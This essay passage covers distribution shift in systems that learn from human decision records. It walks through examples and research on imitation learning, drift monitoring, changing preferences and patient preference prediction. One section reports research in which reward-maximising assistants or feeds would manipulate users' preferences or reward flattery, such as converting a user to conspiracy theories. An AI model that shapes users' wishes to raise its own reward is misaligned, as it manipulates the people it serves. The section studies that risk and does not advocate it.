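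Concept shift is the hard kind to detect. *Per-Prediction Uncertainty Is Not a Regime Detector* (2026) proves that when the inputs don't change at all, no detector that uses only a fixed model's scores can beat chance. In *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, Solozobov (2026) tested this on 1.37 million loans from Lending Club, an American online lender. When he altered the loans' outcomes but not the applicants' details, the readings of his four monitors didn't change in any period. They couldn't have changed, because none of the monitors used the outcomes. His result therefore confirms the logic but doesn't show how often such changes happen. Often the cases will change at the same time, and *Flexible and Efficient Drift Detection without Labels* (2025) notes that a monitor can detect these mixtures.

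The kind of shift an analyst sees also depends on which columns the log has. If outages become more common one year, the change appears as covariate shift when the log has an outage column. If the log doesn't have that column, the change looks like concept shift, because the manager seems to have changed her mind about identical requests.

### Why held-out records don't help

Developers usually test a model on held-out records, meaning past decisions kept out of training. If they pick these at random, the held-out records have the same p(x), p(y | x) and p(y) as the training records. The test therefore estimates how well the model would do on more cases from the period the records cover.

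Suppose the software disagrees with the manager on 5 per cent of requests from small customers and 30 per cent of requests from large ones. If small customers made 80 of every 100 recorded requests, the held-out test gives an error rate of 0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 30 = 10 per cent. If large customers make 70 of every 100 requests next year, the actual rate will be 0.3 × 5 + 0.7 × 30 = 22.5 per cent. If the manager also gets new instructions about large customers, the actual rate could be far from 22.5 per cent, but the held-out test will still give 10 per cent.

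It is better to hold out the most recent months for testing, for example by training a model on January to September and testing it on October to December. This measures shift within the log, but not changes that come after it ends. No split of the 2019 records, for example, would have shown how the pandemic would change cases in the spring of 2020.

### Spring 2020

Instacart, an American grocery delivery company, used a model to predict whether an item would be in stock at a particular shop. *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic* (Vanian, 2020) reports that a metric the company used to evaluate these predictions fell from 93 to 61 per cent, starting in mid-March. Customers who used to buy toilet paper only occasionally had begun to clear the shelves of it. This was largely concept shift, because the same item in the same shop at the same hour was now much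 less likely to be in stock.

It isn't clear what the metric measured. VentureBeat described a drop at the beginning of March of nearly 30 per cent in ordered items being found, so some of the fall from 93 to 61 may reflect empty shelves rather than wrong predictions. But Instacart has written that the gap between predicted and actual availability widened, so the model probably got worse too.

Instacart's engineers started training the model on up to ten days of data instead of several weeks, and updated its predictions every hour instead of every three hours. By June the metric had recovered to about 85 per cent. The company's director of machine learning described the choice as a trade-off between the volume of data and its freshness.

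Hospitals had a similar problem with software that warns of sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection. In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) counted the alerts from one widely used model before and after each health system's first COVID-19 case. The share of patients with an alert each day rose from 9 per cent three weeks before that case to 21 per cent three weeks after. Daily alerts rose from 953 to 1,363, even though the number of patients fell from 10,159 to 6,634.

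This was partly because hospitals had cancelled routine operations, so the remaining patients were sicker on average. But if the only change had been that patients without alerts stayed away, the share of patients with alerts would have risen to just 14 per cent, so the number of patients who triggered alerts must also have increased. The University of Michigan paused the alerts in April 2020 after nurses reported too many of them.

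Wong and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so the extra alerts may have been correct. They point out that part of the problem would remain even then, because hospitals had designed their response to an alert for bacterial sepsis, and that response might not suit a patient with COVID-19.

### When the imitator causes the shift

Software that makes a series of decisions can also create unfamiliar cases itself, without an outside event like the pandemic. Suppose the discount software wrongly gives a customer 20 per cent off, and at the next renewal the customer asks for 30. The manager would have refused the first request, so she never faced the second, and the log contains no example of how to handle it.

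Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, worked out how costly this can be. Suppose a task has T steps and each step costs between 0 and 1. The imitator disagrees with its teacher at a fraction ε of steps, measured in the situations the teacher recorded. Then the imitator's cost can exceed the teacher's by up to

εT²

because there are T steps at which it might make its first mistake, and one mistake can spoil up to T steps. For some tasks the extra cost really does grow this fast.

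With ε = 0.01 and T = 100, the bound limits the imitator's extra cost over the teacher's to 0.01 × 100² = 100. This is useless, because the total cost of 100 steps can't exceed 100 when each step's cost is at most 1. The bound is more informative for a ten-step task, where it limits the extra cost to 1 out of a possible 10.

The actual number of mistakes can be well below the bound. Suppose the imitator has a 1 per cent chance of making its first mistake at each step, and gets every step wrong after that. Over 100 steps it will make about 37 mistakes on average, whereas someone who had tested it on the teacher's recordings would have expected one.

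Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. It works as follows:

1. The developer trains an imitator on the teacher's recordings.
2. The imitator acts, and the developer records the situations it gets into.
3. The teacher says what they would have done in each of those situations.
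4. The developer adds the answers to the data, trains a new imitator on all of it, and goes back to step 2.

The imitator therefore learns what to do after its own mistakes. The extra cost is now at most about

uεT

where u is the most that a single wrong step can add to the total if the teacher takes over immediately afterwards. (There is also a constant that doesn't grow with T.) If u is 1, the same ε and T give a bound of 1 instead of 100. If recovering from a mistake can cost as much as five bad steps, the bound is 5.

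DAgger needs a teacher who can answer questions about situations they didn't choose. The mistakes also have to be recoverable. If the software signs a customer to a ruinous three-year contract, even the manager can't undo it. In the worst case, u is as large as T and the bound goes back to εT². The number of rounds needed for the guarantee grows roughly in proportion to uT. Finally, ε now means the error rate of the best available imitator in the situations the imitators reached. These may be harder than the recorded ones, so using 0.01 for both may be optimistic.

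### A less pessimistic result

Foster, Block and Misra (2024) showed in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?* that imitation from recordings alone doesn't always struggle with long tasks. For over a decade, many researchers had taken the εT² bound to mean that it must. The paper's results concern imitators trained with the log loss, which penalises a model more heavily the lower the probability it gave to the teacher's actual action. Developers normally train language models this way.

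Their main result concerns the number of recordings n, not the error rate ε. With probability at least 1 − δ, the imitator's shortfall is at most

8R log(2|Π|/δ) / n

where R is the largest total reward possible in a run and |Π| is the number of policies the model could have learned. If every step can earn up to 1, then R equals T, so a task twice as long needs twice as many recordings. Under the older analysis it needed four times as many.

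The two results are compatible. If an imitator has an independent 1 per cent chance of error at each step, it will depart from its teacher at least once in 63 per cent of 100-step runs. Foster and colleagues prove that, under their conditions, training on a given number of recordings limits the chance of any departure during a run, and that this limit does not rise with run length. They also prove that, without further assumptions, questioning the teacher cannot improve on this in general. When they trained imitators of a simulated walking robot and an Atari game player, longer runs did not increase the imitators' shortfall in reward, once rewards were scaled to allow for length.

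The conditions are fairly strict, however. The teacher must always do the same thing in the same situation, the model must be able to represent the teacher's policy exactly, and it must share what it learns across all the steps instead of learning each step separately. A manager whose mood affects her decisions breaks the first condition, and for inconsistent teachers the number of recordings needed can again grow with the square of the length. If her decisions depend on outages but the log has no outage column, the model can't represent her policy, which breaks the second. Foster and colleagues still expect that questioning the teacher helps in practice and that instabilities such as copycat imitation are real, but they think the assumptions in current theory are too coarse to explain either.

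### Language-model agents

The same problem occurs in agents that fix software bugs. In *Imitation Learning for Multi-turn LM Agents via On-policy Expert Corrections*, Lauffer, Deng and colleagues (2025) trained smaller models to imitate stronger ones at this task, which can take up to 80 turns of reading files, editing code and running tests. Each turn's input includes everything the agent has done so far. The researchers compared the runs numerically and found that the smaller models' inputs grew less like the stronger models' as a run went on.

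One remedy resembles DAgger. A smaller model starts a task, a stronger one takes over at a random point within the first 30 turns, and the smaller one then trains on what the stronger one did. In one run, the smaller model spent 29 turns failing to find a bug before the stronger model took over and fixed it. An ordinary recording would not show how to recover from such a long failed search.

This method improved the success rate on SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real software problems, by about 14 per cent for a model with 7 billion parameters and 13 per cent for one with 32 billion, relative to plain imitation. The larger model solved 40.0 per cent of the problems. An earlier model trained by plain imitation solved 36.4 per cent when Lauffer and colleagues tested it, but its developers had reported 40.2, so the gain over that model is no bigger than the difference between two tests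 of it. The smaller model's improvement over plain imitation is more convincing. Lauffer and colleagues also found that training a model on its own runs could make it considerably worse, even when they kept only the successful ones. So the training data seem to need a better decision-maker's responses to familiar situations, as well as the situations themselves.

Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026) stayed closer to the original method in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*. At each turn either the student or the teacher acts, and the teacher acts less often as training proceeds. The teacher always supplies the action the student should have taken. Students with 4 and 8 billion parameters solved 27.3 and 29.8 per cent of the problems on the same benchmark, 3.9 and 3.6 percentage points more than with the next best training method. That method also used situations the student had reached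 by itself, so the advantage over plain imitation was at least as large.

In both projects the teacher was another language model, which can answer far more questions than a person can. The discount manager can't comment on every turn of thousands of practice negotiations, so a company whose system learns from people can use these methods only sparingly.

An agent's mistakes can also make further mistakes more likely. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave language models the plan and knowledge needed for a long task, so the models only had to carry it out. The models made more errors when their input contained their own earlier errors. Larger models also showed this effect, but letting a model reason before answering reduced it.

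### Does broad pretraining help?

Pretraining might supply some of the understanding that a record of decisions lacks. Developers train large models on enormous amounts of text and images before they train them on anyone's decisions. Suppose a formula predicts from a professor's past evenings whether the professor will go to the cinema tonight. If the professor has just broken a leg for the first time, the formula has no variable for it, but a language model can use what it learned in pretraining to predict that the trip is now unlikely.

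Many robots now run on vision-language-action models, which take camera images and a written instruction and produce movements. These models usually start from a model pretrained on images and text. *LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested how modest changes affected models that had succeeded at up to 95 per cent of the tasks in LIBERO, a standard simulated test. Moving the camera or starting the robot in a different position reduced success to below 30 per cent. Rewording the instructions made little difference, but further tests showed that the models tended to ignore the instructions completely, so this result is not evidence that they understood language well.

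*LIBERO-PRO* (2025) reports that models scoring above 90 per cent on the standard tasks showed a similar collapse in performance after small changes to the tasks or to the positions of objects. At least in these models, pretraining had not produced a general grasp of what the task was for.

Newer systems do much better. *Recompose and Refine Latent Reasoning Flows for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) tests models trained only on the standard tasks on 10,030 altered ones. OpenVLA, from 2024, succeeded at 15.6 per cent of them, and the paper's own system, FlowMem, at 77.3 per cent. But the improvement is uneven. FlowMem succeeded 88.4 per cent of the time when the camera moved, but only 36.6 per cent when the robot started in a different position. MemoryVLA, another recent system, did better with the changed starting position (50.2 per cent) than with the moved camera (10.3 per cent).

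OpenVLA-OFT scored 69.6 per cent in the same comparison, although it starts from the same pretrained model as OpenVLA and differs in how its developers adapted it to the robot. So the later training on demonstrations seems to matter a great deal, and it can waste the benefits of pretraining.

A language model may handle an unfamiliar written request better than a robot handles an unfamiliar camera angle, though these experiments don't settle that. Even so, pretraining can supply only general knowledge. A model may learn from it that an outage is a good reason for a discount, but someone has to tell the model that this company's service went down last Tuesday, or that the finance director stopped all discounts for large customers this morning.

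### Reweighting the old records

If only the mix of cases has changed, the company can correct for it by counting some old decisions more than others. Lipton and colleagues credit the method to Shimodaira (2000). Each recorded case gets the weight

w(x) = q(x) / p(x)

and the developer trains the model to minimise the weighted sum of its errors. This works because a kind of case with frequency p(x) in the log now counts as if its frequency were p(x) × q(x)/p(x) = q(x). Under label shift the weight is q(y)/p(y) instead.

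In the example with small and large customers, the small ones fell from 80 to 30 per cent of requests and the large ones rose from 20 to 70 per cent. Each old decision about a small customer gets a weight of 30/80 = 0.375, and each one about a large customer gets 70/20 = 3.5. With these weights, the held-out test gives an error rate of 22.5 per cent, which is the correct figure for next year.

The method needs overlap, meaning that every kind of case that occurs now must also occur in the log. If the log has no large customers, p(x) is zero for them and the weight is undefined. Very little overlap is almost as bad. Suppose large customers make 70 per cent of current requests but only one of 100 recorded requests. That one decision gets a weight of 70 and makes up 70 per cent of the total weight, so if the manager decided it differently than she normally would, the model will still treat it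 as her policy for large customers.

Statisticians measure this loss by the effective sample size, (Σw)²/Σw², where w is the weight on each recorded decision. If 20 of the 100 requests came from large customers, the reweighted log carries about as much information as 39 unweighted decisions, but if only one did, it carries about as much as two.

Even with perfect overlap, reweighting can't correct for concept shift, because it only changes how much each old answer counts. If the right answer for large customers has changed, giving their old cases more weight makes the software follow the outdated policy more closely. *Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023) argues that no method can be robust to arbitrary changes in the relation between facts and answers.

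### Watching for shift

A company has to detect a shift before it can correct for it. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) point out that machine-learning systems tend to fail silently, since a model still produces an answer when a case is unlike its training data. They compared ways of detecting a change in the inputs. The best method was to run old and new cases through a pretrained classifier and test statistically whether the two sets of outputs could have come from the same distribution.

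Banks and other lenders often use a simpler measure, the population stability index. It sorts cases into groups and adds up

(qᵢ − pᵢ) × ln(qᵢ/pᵢ)

over the groups, where pᵢ and qᵢ are the old and new shares of group i. According to Solozobov, a common rule of thumb treats anything above 0.2 as drift. When the share of customers who mention a rival goes from 20 to 35 per cent, the index is only about 0.115, so there is no alarm. Yet if the cause was the price rise, the share of customers who would leave has gone from 20 to 50 per cent.

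Statistical tests for drift can also flag unimportant changes. Solozobov cites a study of supply-chain models by Eck and colleagues in which every test result was highly significant but none of the changes mattered in practice. With enough data, a test will detect a difference too small to affect any decision.

More elaborate monitors also miss concept shift. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) proposes tracking how much each fact contributes to a model's predictions, but acknowledges that this doesn't reveal concept shift.

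### Getting fresh answers

The only general remedy for concept shift is to get the right decisions on some new cases. The discount company could ask the manager to decide a random sample of this month's requests without seeing the software's decisions. If the software used to match her 90 per cent of the time, it should match her on about 45 of 50 requests. If it matches her on only 35, something has almost certainly changed. Smaller changes are harder to confirm, and the company would need several hundred requests to tell whether a fall from 90 to 87 per cent was due to chance.

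The sample should be random rather than limited to requests the software handles with low confidence. After a concept shift, the software may make wrong decisions with high confidence, so high-confidence cases need checking too.

A lender has to wait for outcomes if it wants to know whether loans were good, and not just what its staff would have decided. Solozobov gives typical delays of 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit. Instacart could retrain on ten days of data because its shoppers marked each item as found or not found while still in the shop. A lender that trained a model on only ten days of loans would have almost no outcomes to learn from.

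## Preferences that change, and systems that change them

One person's choices accumulate far more slowly than Instacart's stock records, so discarding the old ones does more harm. It can also be a mistake, because people sometimes start choosing differently even though their preferences haven't changed.

### Four explanations for ten orders

Suppose the receptionist's last ten Friday lunch orders went to these caterers, oldest first:

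A A A A B A B B B B

Her taste may have drifted, perhaps because she got tired of A's sandwiches. It may have changed suddenly after a life event, such as a diagnosis of coeliac disease in week 5 that left her little to eat on A's menu. She may be making a temporary exception for a vegan client who arrived in week 5 and is staying for two months. Or her preference may not have changed at all, because it always depended on context. She may always have liked A for small groups and B for large ones, and switched her orders when ten more people began joining the Friday lunch in week 5.

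The orders hardly help to tell these explanations apart. If her preference drifted, suppose her chance of choosing B rose in equal steps from 5 per cent in week 1 to 95 per cent in week 10. Multiplying the chances of the ten orders gives this sequence a probability of 3.1 per cent. If the cause was instead the diagnosis, the client or the larger group, suppose she had a 90 per cent chance each week of picking the caterer that suited her, which was A until week 4 and B from week 5. Only the order in week 6 goes against that pattern, so the probability in all three cases is 0.9⁹ × 0.1, or 3.9 per cent.

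The explanations matter because they call for different uses of the log.

| Explanation | How to use the ten orders | Likely choice for a small lunch in three months |
|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | Give recent orders more weight | B |
| Sudden change | Ignore weeks 1 to 4 | B |
| Temporary exception | Ignore weeks 5 to 10 once the client leaves | A |
| Dependence on context | Keep them all, but separate small groups from large ones | A |

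To choose between them, an analyst would need other facts, such as the number of lunches in each order or the date the client leaves. Adding a column for group size, for example, could show that an apparent concept shift is only a covariate shift.

### How fast to forget

An analyst who doesn't know the cause can compromise by giving old choices less weight. The latest choice gets a weight of 1, the one before it λ, the one before that λ², and so on. The half-life h is the number of choices it takes for a weight to halve. Since λʰ = 0.5,

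λ = 0.5^(1/h)

which is 0.841 for a half-life of 4 choices and 0.974 for a half-life of 26, or half a year of Fridays.

The effective sample size from the previous section, (Σw)²/Σw², gives the cost of forgetting. In a long log the weights add up to 1/(1 − λ) and their squares to 1/(1 − λ²), so the effective size is

(1 − λ²)/(1 − λ)² = (1 + λ)/(1 − λ)

The estimate rests on about 12 effective observations with a half-life of 4 and about 75 with a half-life of 26, however long the log is. If the receptionist chooses afresh each week and picks A 80 per cent of the time, the estimate will typically be off by 12 percentage points with the short half-life and 5 with the long one. If she often just presses "order again", both estimates will be less reliable.

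But an estimate with a long half-life adjusts slowly to a sudden change. After n new choices, the old ones still carry a share λⁿ of the total weight, which falls to half after 4 new choices with the short half-life and after 26 with the long one. Suppose the receptionist switches overnight from choosing A 80 per cent of the time to choosing it 20 per cent of the time. On average, the estimate with the short half-life will fall to 50 per cent after a month, and the estimate with the long one after six months. Getting nine-tenths of the way to 20 per cent takes about 13 orders with the short half-life and 86 with the long one.

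A short half-life gives too much weight to temporary exceptions. If the client stays for only three Fridays and the receptionist orders from B each time, those three orders carry 41 per cent of the weight with a half-life of 4, compared with 8 per cent with a half-life of 26. No half-life suits the receptionist who chooses by group size, because her old orders for small groups are as informative as her new ones.

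Keeping both estimates and comparing them may help. Four orders after the sudden change, the short estimate will average 50 per cent and the long one 74. This gap is about twice the short estimate's typical error, which is a good reason to ask the receptionist what has changed.

### Tracking change in long histories

Jiang and colleagues looked for changing preferences in the social media histories behind PersonaMem-v3. They tracked 1,554 pairings of a user with a type of content over 30 days. In 77 per cent of the pairings, the user kept coming back to the content. Interest faded in 13 per cent, a new interest grew in 8 per cent, and interest came in a short burst in about 1 per cent.

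These labels describe patterns of engagement but don't identify their causes. Someone's interest in cruises may fade because their taste has changed, or because they have already taken one. Thirty days is also too short to reveal slow drift. The users in the underlying dataset are also synthetic. To protect privacy, each one is sampled from the pooled histories of about ten people with similar interests, so some apparent changes may only reflect differences between those people.

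The benchmark requires less evidence for a short-term interest than for a lasting preference. An explicit action, such as a like, counts as one point, and an implicit one, such as watching most of a video, counts as half a point. A lasting preference needs 20 points if the evidence is explicit and 50 if it is implicit, while a short-term interest needs 3. Requiring 20 points for every interest would miss most of the brief ones, such as interest in a holiday.

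Jiang and colleagues tested whether assistants can track change by asking them questions after a user's short-term interest had expired. GPT-5.5 did best when it kept a written summary of the user and revised it as the history progressed. It scored about 80 per cent, though 26 per cent of its answers still relied on the expired interest. With the user's whole history in its prompt, it scored 73 per cent. With Mem0, a commercial memory system that stores short dated facts and retrieves those most similar to the question, it scored 57 per cent, and 51 per cent of its answers were out of date. Retrieval by similarity can match a note about planning a cruise to a question about holidays even after the cruise is over. Agents that searched the history themselves gave outdated answers 37 to 40 per cent of the time, between the rates for the written summary and Mem0.

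This is mainly a test of temporary exceptions. Another task comes closer to testing dependence on context. In it, the user has moved to a new city without mentioning it and asks for a local recommendation. Seven of the eight systems scored between 47 and 53 per cent, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 70 per cent.

Systems did better when users stated what they wanted. In feed-ranking tasks, systems scored 73 to 78 out of 100 at following an instruction to show more or less of a topic, including up to a week later. They scored 45 to 60 when they had to use a short-term interest while it lasted and drop it afterwards. The tasks may differ in other ways, but an instruction removes the need to guess why someone's behaviour changed.

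*AlpsBench* (Xiao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) is based on 2,500 real conversations between people and chatbots, each with 6 to 249 turns. In one task, a model receives its stored notes on a user and a new conversation, and has to keep, add or modify notes accordingly. It is scored from 0 to 1 on F1, which combines the share of the model's notes that are right with the share of the right notes that it found. GPT-5.2 scored highest, at 0.78, and GPT-4.1-mini scored lowest, at 0.62.

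Xiao and colleagues conclude that updating memories is hard even for the strongest models. Some of the difficulty may come from the task itself, because two people who checked the data independently matched each other's notes with an F1 of only 0.84. The original conversations are real, but GPT-5.2 wrote the new ones, so the changes of mind are scripted and GPT-5.2 may have had an advantage. The score also combines notes that should change with notes that should stay the same, so a model could miss many changes and still score fairly well.

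### Systems that produce the preferences they read

A user's history on social media also depends on what the platform showed them. Suppose a user would click on 30 per cent of gardening posts and 30 per cent of chess posts. If early luck leads the feed to show her 90 gardening posts and 10 chess posts, she will click on about 27 and 3. Software that counts clicks will infer that she likes gardening nine times as much as chess, and will show her even fewer chess posts.

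The platform can correct this feedback loop by dividing clicks by posts shown, and by showing some posts at random so that it keeps learning about both topics. The correction works because the user's tastes haven't changed. But months of gardening posts might make her keener on gardening. She would then click on a larger share of them, and the corrected figures would accurately measure a preference that the feed had helped to create.

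Perdomo and colleagues (2020) use the term performative prediction for predictions that affect the outcomes they predict. When a developer retrains a model on the resulting data, the new model changes the data again. They call a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the data that results from its use, so that retraining leaves it unchanged.

Suppose the feed shows more gardening posts the more likely it thinks the user is to click on one. If it predicts a click rate of p, the extra exposure makes her actual rate

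0.2 + 0.5p

A feed that starts by predicting a user's interest in gardening at 20 per cent will observe 30 per cent. After retraining, it will predict 30 and observe 35, and it will eventually settle at 40. Its predictions are then exactly right on average, so ordinary monitoring won't show a problem, even though half of the user's interest in gardening comes from the feed.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining settles in this way if the data respond weakly enough to the model and the measure of error is mathematically well behaved. In the gardening example, each extra point of predicted interest has to add less than one point of actual interest. If it added 1.2 points, the prediction would climb until it reached 100 per cent.

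Another model can have a smaller error than the stable one. When the feed predicts 40 per cent, its average squared error is 0.24. If it predicted that the user would never click, and so showed her almost no gardening posts, the error would fall to 0.20, because someone who rarely clicks is easier to predict. A developer who searched for the lowest error could therefore end up with a feed that makes its users more predictable.

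### Which self should count

*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) analyses software that maximises a person's satisfaction over time and can also change what satisfies them. In the paper's model, the reward function depends on θ, the person's state of mind, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each action can change θ as well as the situation. A person may approve of an action in one state of mind and condemn it in another, so someone has to decide which θ to use when scoring actions.

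In their example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories but would want to if he became a conspiracy theorist. The first one he sees scores −100 because he dislikes it, but it also converts him, so each later one scores 100. The total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and 100 after three. Software that plans three or more steps ahead and scores each step by what Bob thinks at the time therefore does best by converting him.

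Shorter planning would protect Bob, but it can cause other problems. For example, software that ignores the future will choose clickbait, which raises engagement today but erodes trust later. Carroll and colleagues note that YouTube explored longer planning partly to avoid clickbait.

In another example from Carroll and colleagues, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order fast food. Carroll and colleagues compare eight answers to whose wishes should count, and the table applies each to Alice.

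| Whose wishes count | What the assistant might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Alice's at each moment | Order the food, and soothe her worries about health so that she is easier to satisfy | Rewards changing her |
| Alice's at the end | Talk her into whatever will leave her most satisfied | Ignores her earlier objections completely |
| Alice's at the start | Refuse fast food indefinitely | Can lock in wishes she has outgrown |
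| Those she would have had without the assistant | Follow the wishes she would have developed alone | Gives up on helping her to develop better ones |
| Alice's at each moment, with influence forbidden | Help only in ways that leave her wishes as they would have been | May rule out nearly everything |
| Alice's now, ignoring the future | Order the food | Can still influence her, as clickbait does |
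| Those of one chosen Alice, such as a better-informed one | Do what that Alice would want | Someone has to choose which Alice |
| Those of every possible Alice | Act only if none of them would be worse off than with no assistant | May rule out any action |

An assistant that acts on Alice's starting wishes may still change her preferences. Carroll and colleagues adapt a case from the philosopher Derek Parfit in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but becoming one would make him hate it. An assistant that served his original ambition would push him to become a poet and keep him one after he had come to hate it.

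All eight answers either permit influence that people may object to or are too cautious to be useful. Carroll and colleagues suspect there may be no definitive answer. They are somewhat reassured that people manage to help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of how to do it.

The examples are small and invented. They show what certain goals would reward, but they aren't evidence that an existing feed has changed anyone's preferences. The goals are common, however. Many recommender systems maximise clicks, which resembles scoring each moment by what the user wants at the time. Chatbot developers often train their systems on people's judgments of finished answers, which is closer to scoring by what the user wants at the end, and can reward flattery.

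Carroll and colleagues judge whether a system has influenced people by comparing how people's preferences develop with how they would have developed without the system. A company can estimate the latter only if it has data on comparable people who didn't use the system. A record of decisions by users who all saw the same feed doesn't allow this comparison.

### Patients who can no longer speak

When a coma or dementia leaves a patient unable to make decisions, doctors usually turn to a relative or another surrogate. In many countries, the surrogate is supposed to choose what the patient would have chosen. *Paediatric Preference Prediction* splits this standard into a factual question, what the patient would have decided in these circumstances, and a moral claim, that others should follow that decision.

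Surrogates often mispredict what patients would choose. In a 2006 review of studies that used hypothetical cases, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler found that surrogates predicted patients' choices correctly 68 per cent of the time. Discussing these choices beforehand may not help much. According to *I Wish I Knew*, it seems only to make surrogates less likely to say they don't know.

In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed using a large survey to predict a patient's choice. The survey would link people's treatment preferences to traits such as age, education and religion, according to *From inferring preferences to enabling choice*. Critics replied that a decision about one patient should reflect that patient's own values, even if the statistics are accurate for similar people.

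Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*, proposed training a language model on a patient's own emails, medical records, past treatment decisions and questionnaire answers. The model would predict which treatment the patient would want, how much they would want their family involved, and how sure they would be. Earp and colleagues argued that it would be useful even if it were only somewhat more accurate than surrogates, since surrogates do little better than chance when the best treatment is medically unclear.

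In *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026), most of the same researchers answer their critics. One objection is that people present an edited version of themselves on social media. Earp and colleagues accept this but point out that people may do the same when discussing their future care with a doctor. Starke and Jox object that a language model might default to the majority view in its original training data, which would be worst for patients with unusual wishes. Earp and colleagues consider this a technical problem that experiments can resolve. Biller-Andorno and colleagues argue that a predictor used to overrule relatives or resolve their disputes should be clearly more accurate than the relatives. This seems right, although a patient with no relatives could benefit from a less accurate predictor.

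It is also hard to find out whether a prediction was correct. The patient can't confirm it and may die. Even a patient who recovers may have changed because of the illness. Researchers can instead ask healthy people about hypothetical cases and compare their answers with the predictions.

The Institute of the History and Ethics in Medicine's *Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) describes the first test of a working predictor, which Starke and Jox helped to develop. It used survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One version used demographic facts, another facts likely to be in medical records, and a third added richer information about the person's preferences. All three were more accurate than the participants' partners, and the best reached 70.6 per cent.

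This is encouraging, but the test used survey answers about one treatment and was not a clinical trial. The predictor also isn't the language model that Earp and colleagues proposed, which they had not finished or formally tested by April 2026. As with the Texas magistrates, the accuracy figure needs a baseline, because a program that always gave the more common answer might do nearly as well.

Patients' preferences may also change after they state them. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which most patients' end-of-life wishes were stable, but about 30 per cent changed unpredictably. Suppose a predictor correctly predicts 70.6 per cent of people's current answers to a yes-or-no question, and 30 per cent of people later reverse their answer. If the reversals are unrelated to the predictor's errors, its predictions will match only about 58 per cent of the later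 answers. A relative who relies on an old conversation also risks missing a change in the patient's wishes.

The record of choices stops when a patient loses capacity, so giving older choices less weight doesn't solve the problem of changing preferences. If the illness changed what the patient wants, there will be no new choices to correct the estimate. Earp and colleagues imagine a predictor that cites an email from 1990 in which a man wrote that he would never want to be kept alive if he couldn't communicate. They call this a relevant but not decisive reason. He may have held that view ever since, or changed his mind when he first became ill.

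The predictor is meant to infer the wishes the patient had when last able to decide, but these may conflict with the patient's current attitudes. For example, a woman with dementia who once said she would refuse treatment may now seem to enjoy her days. Earp and colleagues say that doctors should ask about these current attitudes, both as clues to the earlier ones and because they may matter in their own right.

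Ballantyne and Style suggest using the predictor earlier, to draft instructions for future care while the person can still approve or edit them. The predictor could then be wrong about a third of the person's wishes and still be useful, as long as they read the draft carefully.

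## Present intent and what an assistant remembers

A person's preferences can stay the same while what they want done changes from one request to the next. In *When More Data Is Not Enough*, Askour and Merimi (2026) describe a furniture shopper whose past purchases show a taste for large, dark pieces, and who now asks for help making a small bedroom feel more spacious. She might buy another black wardrobe for the living room, but a shop that recommends one for the bedroom has misunderstood her request.

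In *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason* (1987), the philosopher Michael Bratman argued that a desire only influences what someone will do, whereas an intention settles it. A man who wants to play basketball this afternoon still has to weigh that against his wish to finish some work. Once he intends to play, he normally stops weighing the two and starts planning how to get to the court. His intention also rules out conflicting plans, such as meeting a friend across town at the same hour. Likewise, a preference only ranks options, while the shopper's aim rules out the black wardrobe for this bedroom, however highly she ranks black wardrobes in general.

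If "preference" means a ranking that takes everything into account, as Hausman proposes, then her ranking of wardrobes for this bedroom already reflects her aim. But the log can't show that ranking, because it contains only purchases for other rooms. And an intention doesn't always follow from a preference. In another of Bratman's examples, a man can stop at one of two bookshops after work and finds them equally attractive. He has to pick one, but even perfect knowledge of his preferences wouldn't show which one he intends to visit.

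G. E. M. Anscombe's *Intention* (1957) has an example that closely fits decision records. A man shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the man's list includes butter and he buys margarine instead, he can't fix the mistake by changing the list. If the detective writes "butter" when the man bought margarine, the detective's list needs correcting. A decision record is like the detective's list, which can be accurate about every purchase and still not show that the man went out for butter.

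Anscombe also connected intention with the question "Why?", in the sense of asking for a person's reason. If the shopper bought her black wardrobe because her old flat had high ceilings and no cupboards, the purchase is weak evidence of what she wants for a small bedroom, but purchase logs rarely include such reasons.

The shopper's history is still useful once her goal is clear. If the assistant suggests mirrors to make the room feel larger, her past purchases are a good reason to show her mirrors with dark frames.

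### From a saved note to an answer

The language model behind an assistant doesn't normally remember earlier conversations by itself. Other software saves information about the user and adds some of it to the model's prompt.

Some assistants save whole conversations, and others save short notes that a language model writes about them. *PERSONATRAIL* (Yang, Ki and colleagues, 2026) describes a memory of the second kind for agents that browse the web. A language model splits the user's browsing log wherever the user seems to start a new activity. The system joins related pieces into episodes, each with a title, times and page addresses. It then groups similar episodes, and the model writes a general note about each group, recording, for example, a favourite website or type of product. A note like this can easily leave out the circumstances, so three purchases for a large living room might become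 "likes large, dark furniture".

When a request arrives, the system has to find relevant notes. It usually turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. It then compares the request q with each note m by their cosine similarity,

cos(q, m) = (q · m) / (|q| |m|)

which is 1 when the two lists point in the same direction and 0 when they are at right angles. The system built by Yang and colleagues takes the six most similar episodes and the six most similar general notes. A language model scores each from 0 to 10 for usefulness, and the system discards anything below 5. At most three episodes and four general notes go into the prompt.

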